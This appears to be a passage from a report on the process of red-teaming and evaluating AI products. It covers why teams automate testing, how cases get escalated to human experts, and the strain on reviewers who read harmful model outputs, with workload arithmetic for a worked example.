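Teams usually automate because people can't keep up. Microsoft's red team wrote in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the number of products had made fully manual testing impractical, so it built a tool for its testers. Wallace and colleagues also call existing red teaming a bottleneck. In *Beyond manual red teaming*, the consultancy Faculty presents its system as a way to help experts rather than replace them.

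In these examples, a case reaches an expert because it looks severe, because a contestant appeals, or because the result is surprising, like the one stored human attack that seemed to work on GPT-5.6. All of these depend on somebody noticing something, so an organisation that relies on them alone will miss failures that its grader passed and nobody complained about.

### The strain on the people who read

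The costs above don't include the strain of reading harmful material for hours. CounselBench's professionals read questions about trauma, domestic violence and grief, and Li and colleagues limited the number of answers per question partly to reduce fatigue. Red teamers may have to read worse material, since they are trying to produce it.

Screening with a model reduces how much experts have to read but concentrates the worst answers in the flagged pile. If half of the 500 flagged answers in the worked case are real failures, an expert assigned to that pile will see a failure in about every second answer, while one assigned to the random sample might see none. Mixing the two piles brings the share of failures below a third for every reader. It also hides which answers the grader flagged, so the flags are less likely to influence the experts.

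A developer could limit how long each person spends on this work each day, but the work would then take longer to finish. At two hours a day, one expert would need more than five weeks to do the 55 hours of reading in the worked case.
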